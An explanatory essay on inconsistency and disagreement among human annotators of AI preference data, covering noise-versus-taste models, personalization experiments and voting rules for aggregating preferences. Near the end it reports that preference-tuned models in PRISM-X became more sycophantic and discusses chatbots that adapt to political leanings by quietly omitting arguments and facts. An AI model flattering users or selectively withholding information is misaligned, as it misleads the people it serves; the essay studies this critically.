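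Suppose a theme has ten prompts that range from innocent to appalling. One annotator rates all ten 90, while another rates the innocent ones 10 and the appalling ones 90. The second annotator will tend to have the higher ratio, even if both would repeat their own ratings exactly a week later. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators are stricter, since people who rate nearly everything in a harmful theme as very harmful have a high average and little variance.

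The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of low-ratio annotators reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of high-ratio annotators reversed it on 11. Seventeen of 150 prompts is only 11%, and the result comes close to 18.6% only if the two counts are added to make 28. Removing either half of the annotators reverses some verdicts, so many of the reversals may occur because borderline prompts are sensitive to who is on the panel.

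The finding that demographics don't predict inconsistency is based on the same ratio. Among 97 annotators, none of 14 demographic, psychological and behavioural characteristics had a clear effect on it. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio. Differences between annotators accounted for only about 11%, so personal characteristics could explain little of it. Traits predict the ratings themselves slightly better. Li and colleagues found that they explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

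### Better models, more data or more attention

One could accept that people are inconsistent and leave the problem to a better statistical model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a "rationality" parameter κ, in effect changing the Bradley–Terry formula to

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\kappa_a (r(A) - r(B)))$$

An annotator with a κ of 0 chooses at random, and one with a large κ nearly always picks the response with the higher score. But κ is the same for everything a person judges, so it can't represent someone who is careful about medical advice and indifferent to greetings.

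More elaborate models can let consistency vary by item as well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist and that a person who picks A 75% of the time may have a real but weak preference. They object that the four categories need different remedies. A developer can't tell from a noise parameter whether to drop an item, reword it or keep it. This objection seems right, but it supports collecting repeated judgments alongside a better model.

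A second reply is that errors average out in large datasets, which is true of random errors. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random before training a reward model, the model's accuracy at picking the better response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs where the responses were closest in quality did far more damage than reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart. This test exaggerates the danger from ordinary uncertainty, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted set, whereas people who can't decide between two responses pick either one. Systematic effects are more serious, because a wording that makes most people rate a request 15 points higher will bias a million ratings as much as a hundred.

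Inattention could also explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. But people who pass a check can lose concentration later, especially on dull items. A score of 10 for a polite greeting could as easily be a slip as a sign that the person has no preference. The difference matters because care can't produce a stable score from someone who has no view.

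### Careless annotators and the slope spread

The effect of inconsistency on the slope spread τ depends on whether all annotators are equally inconsistent. Suppose all annotators prefer lists to prose and would have a slope of −0.6 if they chose carefully. If the random influence on everyone's choices doubles, every slope shrinks to −0.3 and τ is still zero. If instead half stay careful and half click at random, the slopes are −0.6 and 0. The mean is again −0.3, but τ is now 0.3. The bell-curve formula would then estimate that 16% of annotators prefer prose, although none do.

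The table compares these two populations with a third, which has the same mean and τ as the second but contains people with opposite tastes. The figures are for 300 annotators whose slopes each have a standard error of 0.15. A slope counts as clearly positive if it is more than two standard errors above zero. The last column is for repeated pairs that differ only in format, with |z| about 2.5 as before.

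| Population | Mean | τ | Clearly positive slopes | Same choice on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone likes lists but chooses noisily (−0.3) | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| Half like lists (−0.6), half click at random (0) | −0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 70% and 50% |
| 80% like lists (−0.45), 20% like prose (+0.30) | −0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 63% and 56% |

The number of clearly positive slopes distinguishes the second population from the third. Counting all positive estimates would not distinguish them, because half of the random clickers (75 people) would have a positive estimate by chance.

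Economists who study choices such as travel routes use the term "scale heterogeneity" for differences in how randomly people choose. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, warn that if people differ in this way, a model with uncorrelated slopes will overstate their differences in taste. The random-slope measure has this weakness because Movva and colleagues estimated each feature separately.

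Estimating all the slopes together would help but wouldn't fully distinguish noise from taste. A noisy person has small slopes on everything, so noise makes the sizes of different slopes correlate across people, but correlated tastes can do this too. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give the example of anglers who care more than others about both the number of fish and the beauty of the site. They conclude that none of the models they examined can separate the two explanations.

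The published slopes give a rough upper limit on the effect of carelessness in Community Alignment. If annotators differed only in how carefully they chose, τ would be the same fraction of the average slope for every feature. That fraction is 0.56 (0.22/0.39) for practical suggestions and 1.14 (0.42/0.37) for prose instead of lists. Even if carelessness caused all the variation for practical suggestions, it would give prose a τ of about 0.21, accounting for a quarter of the observed variance. The share of annotators who prefer prose would then be between 12% and 15% instead of 19%. The estimate assumes that people are equally careful about format and content, and that carefulness is unrelated to taste. The result suggests that annotators really do disagree about prose, though the minority who prefer it may be smaller than the formula implies.

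Repeating items would show whether choices that the slopes don't explain are consistent. A choice that depends on something the regression leaves out, such as humour, looks random, but the annotator is likely to make it again when the same pair reappears. If an annotator's slope for lists is near zero but they repeat 85% of their choices, they are probably choosing carefully for other reasons. An annotator who repeats only half of their choices either has no preference between most of the responses or isn't paying attention. A few pairs in which one response is plainly irrelevant would distinguish these two cases, because only an inattentive annotator would choose the irrelevant response.

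Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are too few to judge one annotator, since someone with a true self-agreement of 80% could easily score from 60% to 95%. With 300 annotators, though, twenty repeats each would estimate the average self-agreement to within about two percentage points.

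## What happens when models are trained on group or individual preferences

A difference between people's preferences is useful to a developer only if it improves predictions of choices the model hasn't seen. Experiments that test this have found small gains from training on individual preferences and little evidence that a model trained on one demographic group's data suits that group better.

### A personal slope for one feature

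Movva and colleagues tested whether an annotator's own slope for prose over lists helps predict that person's other choices in Community Alignment. They fitted a global model, with the same slopes for everyone, to the half of annotators who had made fewer than 100 comparisons. For each of the other annotators, they kept the global slopes and added a personal offset δ_a to the slope for prose. They estimated this offset from 1 to 16 of the person's conversations and tested the predictions on the rest.

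A few conversations contain very few choices between prose and a list, so an offset fitted freely to them would be mostly noise. The researchers therefore start from the assumption that δ_a comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the variance of the slope between annotators. In practice, this means choosing the offset that maximizes

$$\log L(\delta_a) - \frac{\delta_a^2}{2\tau^2}$$

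The first term is higher when the offset fits the person's choices better, and the second penalizes distance from the global slope. For prose, τ is 0.42, so the penalty for an offset of 0.42 is half a unit of log-likelihood. For a feature with a τ of 0.07, the penalty for the same offset would be 18 units, and almost nobody's choices could improve the first term enough to outweigh it.

The penalty pulls each estimate toward the global slope, most strongly for people with few comparisons. The model keeps roughly τ²/(τ² + s_a²) of the offset that a person's choices suggest, where s_a is the standard error of their slope. Suppose someone's choices suggest a slope of +0.23, which is 0.60 above the average of −0.37. After one conversation, or two to three comparisons, the model keeps about 10% of the offset and estimates a slope of −0.31. After 16 conversations, or about 41 comparisons, it keeps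 64% and estimates +0.02. The penalty also gives a finite slope to someone who has always chosen the list, which a separate regression can't do.

Personalizing this one slope raised the AUC on held-out conversations by up to 1.1%, with the largest gain at 16 conversations. A much larger gain was hardly possible, because only 16% of pairs offer a choice between prose and a list. In those pairs, knowing everyone's exact slope would raise accuracy from about 68% to 73%, which is 0.8 percentage points over the whole dataset. AUC and accuracy are different scales, but a gain of about 1% is roughly what we should expect if the estimated τ is right.

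With few conversations, predictions improved faster when Movva and colleagues picked the examples with the largest values of the feature rather than random ones. After one random conversation, only a little over a third of annotators would have seen a pair that offers a choice between prose and a list. A developer could similarly show new users a few answers in both formats.

The experiment shows that the differences persist across conversations, but they may not be differences in taste. Differences in what people ask about, or in how carefully they choose, would also persist and improve the predictions. The researchers note that they could run the test on only one dataset, and that even Community Alignment has too little data per person to estimate many slopes at once. They don't report the equivalent test for groups, which would give everyone in an age band, for example, the same offset.

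### Personal training with PRISM participants

PRISM has much less data per person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. The participants had stable differences in how much weight they gave to several features, especially length. But half of them had held six conversations or fewer, which was too little to estimate these weights well. Adding what the researchers knew about a person improved predictions of that person's other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everyone's pooled choices improved them by 1.11. Real differences between people can therefore do little to improve predictions until there is enough data about each person.

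Pooled training also worked better than describing the user in *P-GenRM* (2026). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judging PRISM responses was right 53.0% of the time with the participant's demographics in its prompt, and 56.2% with the participant's past preferences instead. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model fine-tuned on the comparisons was right 63.3% of the time.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested personalized training with the people who had supplied the data. They fine-tuned one small Llama model on all participants' pooled preferences. They trained another on the same data, but it also learned a short numerical code for each participant and received that code with the person's messages. Two years after giving the original ratings, participants scored both models higher than the generic one on a 100-point scale, the pooled model by 4.3 points and the personalized model by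 5.8. Pooled training alone therefore produced about three-quarters of the personalized model's improvement.

The personalized model still had a significant advantage over the generic one after the researchers adjusted for its longer answers, so the training did more than add length. The small gap between the two trained models could mean that people mostly want the same things. It could also mean, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, that a pooled model already adapts to people based on what they ask. If people who want a certain kind of answer also tend to ask certain kinds of question, the model can learn the connection without information about who is asking.

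Results on benchmarks can look much better. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained a reward model with several specialized scorers and adapted it to new preferences by changing each scorer's weight. With 50 examples, its accuracy rose by 25.8 points on RPR, a benchmark of synthetic preferences that follow explicit criteria. Real annotators are less consistent and seldom judge by a single criterion, so we shouldn't expect gains this large with them.

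### Training on one group's judgments

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) studied fairness in content moderation by showing 1,000 annotators 20 pairs of comments each. The comments in each pair were often toxic and had nearly the same meaning, but referred to different groups, such as two religions. Annotators could answer that deleting only one comment would be unfair, that one was more justifiable to delete, or that deleting either one alone would be justifiable. The study counted every answer except the first as "not unfair". It therefore measured views on equal treatment rather than how toxic a comment seems. The researchers chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed most, so the results don't measure how much people disagree about ordinary comments.

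People's own opinions differed by education, age and politics. The odds of answering "not unfair" were 0.79 times as high for annotators whose education ended with high school as for those with a bachelor's degree, which would turn a 40% chance into about 35%. The odds ratio was 0.81 for independents compared with Democrats, and 0.85 for people aged 38 or over compared with younger people. The paper's text says younger people were more in favour of equal treatment, but an odds ratio of 0.85 means that older people were. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity made no clear difference. As described, the regression has no term for the annotator, so the p-values are probably too small.

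Lerner and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each group's labels. To have enough data, they used annotators' guesses about how the average American would answer, so the classifiers learned how each group sees public opinion rather than what its members think. The table gives each classifier's balanced accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Whose labels the classifier predicts | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
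|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White annotators | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-White annotators | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 or over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

Training on a group's own labels gave the better result in only two of the six rows. If the groups had distinct views that a classifier could learn, it should have done so in all six. White annotators' labels produced the better classifier for both racial groups, and younger annotators' labels did so for both age groups. Differences in the amount or consistency of the data could explain this even if the groups' views did not differ. Classifiers trained on labels from Democrats, independents and Republicans scored within two points of one another on each political group's labels.

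A majority vote among the classifiers, which gave each group equal weight, worked better than a single classifier trained on all the labels. The vote was significantly more accurate for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly less accurate for none. However, voting among several classifiers often improves accuracy regardless of how the training data is divided. To tell whether the demographic split helped, we would need to compare this vote with one among classifiers trained on labels from random subsets of annotators.

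In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots instead of classifiers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. Training on women's ratings made models 3.5 points less toxic on a 100-point scale than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings made them 4.9 points more emotionally aware than training on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' responses was 4.6 points. The researchers did not train separate models for the two countries.

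All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models. But the models learned from the same raters, so this doesn't show that another sample of liberals and conservatives would produce the same gap. Shuffling the group labels between raters and retraining would show how large a gap can arise by chance. The experiment is evidence that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour, but we don't know whether conservatives would prefer the model trained on conservatives' ratings, because members of the groups didn't judge the finished models.

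How ratings were combined mattered more than whose ratings they were. Compared with no fine-tuning, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, majority voting reduced it by 15.8, and using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 3.9. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so requiring unanimity discarded most of the data. Lack of data is less likely to explain why majority voting did worse than keeping every rating, because averaging also leaves one label per response but reduced toxicity by 22.9 points.

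Training on data from a whole country has had mixed results. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), fine-tuning models for German culture brought their answers closer to those of population subgroups in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and moved them further away in 49.7%. Even for subgroups within Germany, it helped in only 18 of 48 comparisons. In *CommunityBench* (2026), by contrast, a model trained on the preferences of particular communities predicted individuals' survey answers better than one with demographic information in its prompt. This suggests that training is a better way to use group data than prompting, but it doesn't show how well either would do against a person's own past choices.

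### Average, personalize, represent or vote

When annotators disagree about a preference, a developer can average their preferences, personalize the model, reproduce the range of preferences in the population, or apply a voting rule. The choice between a list and prose of the same length shows how these approaches differ. Based on the published slopes, annotators choose the list about 68% of the time, and about 81% of them lean toward lists. The table gives the share of choices that a chatbot would match under each approach.

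| Rule | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Always write a list | 68% |
| Follow each user's exact slope | 73% |
| Write a list 68% of the time, at random | 57% |
| Follow a randomly chosen annotator's leaning | 61% |

Suppose most users prefer lists and a minority prefer prose. A model trained on the average preference or the majority vote will give everyone a list. This requires no information about the user, but the people who prefer prose never get it. If the same people are in the minority on many features, the responses will suit them poorly in many ways. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that different reward models tended to favour the same demographic groups' opinions on survey questions, which gives some reason to worry about this.

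Personalization gives the best match, though the 73% assumes perfect knowledge of each person's slope. Reproducing the population's choices at random gives the worst match, because it often gives prose to people who want lists and vice versa. Random reproduction makes more sense when the goal is to capture the range of answers, for example when researchers use a model to simulate a survey.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this distributional pluralism and describes two alternatives. A steerable model can adopt a particular perspective on request, and an Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers in one response. Presenting a range suits disputed moral questions better than formatting choices, because a response can explain three positions but can't usefully be both a list and prose. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable and which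 population the model should represent, and the paper acknowledges that both decisions are hard. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few researchers have tried to match a model's answers to a distribution of human values.

Voting rules differ mainly in whether strong preferences count for more. Suppose 60% of people have a slope of +0.1 on a feature and 40% have a slope of −0.5. The average slope is −0.14, so a developer who maximizes average benefit would avoid the feature, while a majority vote would include it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that people have no reason to misreport their preferences when each request is voted on separately, because exaggerating doesn't give a vote more weight. The same is true of following one randomly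 chosen person. Averaging slopes does give people a reason to misreport, but the paper shows how a developer can maximize average benefit while limiting the harm to any individual or group. The proofs assume that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same features, as in the slope models here.

With three or more options, majorities can form a cycle, so that no option beats all the others. Suppose lists beat prose by 60% to 40%, prose beats tables by 70% to 30%, and tables beat lists by 60% to 40%. A maximal lottery solves this by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no option would be preferred to the lottery's choice more than half the time on average. In this example, it chooses lists half the time and prose and tables a quarter of the time each. If one option beats every other, the lottery always chooses it, however narrow its majorities, so a change from 51% to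 49% support can reverse the result completely.

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries to protect groups from this. Suppose one group prefers lists to prose by 70% to 30%, and another group of the same size prefers prose by 60% to 40%. Lists win 55% overall, so a maximal lottery always chooses them, even though they win only 40% in the second group. A robust lottery chooses lists two-thirds of the time and prose one-third. Its lowest win rate against either format, in either group, is 43%. On LMArena, the maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery chose among four models to serve speakers of different languages better.

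This is a sensible way to choose which models to offer. It is less suitable for formatting, because users would probably be annoyed if their answers changed format at random, and it is easy to ask them which format they want.

### Which preferences to personalize

Movva and colleagues recommend personalizing formatting but not political or other value-laden features. A user can see at once whether an answer is a list and ask for a different format, which needn't change the information. But if a chatbot adapts to a user's preference for left-wing or right-wing answers, it may create an echo chamber by leaving out arguments and facts without the user knowing.

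PRISM-X gives this worry some indirect support. The two fine-tuned models were more sycophantic than the others by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers of the same length. During conversations, more sycophancy from either the participant or the model predicted more from the other on the next turn. But the fine-tuned models' increase in sycophancy came from training on preferences in general, including pooled ones, and Kirk and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's political views became narrower.

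The line between format and values isn't always clear. A grieving user may want a reply that affirms their faith, and without personalization, they get the developer's default. One solution is to follow such preferences when users state them, but not to infer them from behaviour. Participants in PRISM-X rated methods that rely on explicit judgments or stated preferences as more acceptable (an average of 74 out of 100) than methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history (53).

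Questions about people's preferences should be concrete. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings, but how they prioritized broad qualities such as factuality and creativity didn't predict this weight. People can also correct a model's inferences about their preferences if these are in plain language. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, restricted preference models to about ten named dimensions and let users edit the inferences. Both steps improved predictions of held-out choices in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each.

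Asking users what they prefer works better than inferring it from their demographic group. Knowing a user's age removes only about 1% of the uncertainty about their slope for prose, while seeing them choose once between prose and a list removes about a sixth. A default based on age would therefore be almost useless after a single choice, and until then it would stereotype many people. The stereotype may be wrong even on average. In the models Occhipinti and colleagues tested, demographic profiles worsened the match with minority groups, though only after instruction training and mainly on offensiveness.

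Group labels are still useful for checking which groups a model works poorly for. The classifier that Lerner and colleagues trained on everyone's labels had a balanced accuracy of 64.5% for White annotators and 57.4% for non-White annotators. A developer who finds such a gap could look for the cause, and perhaps collect more data, without assuming anything about what an individual user wants.
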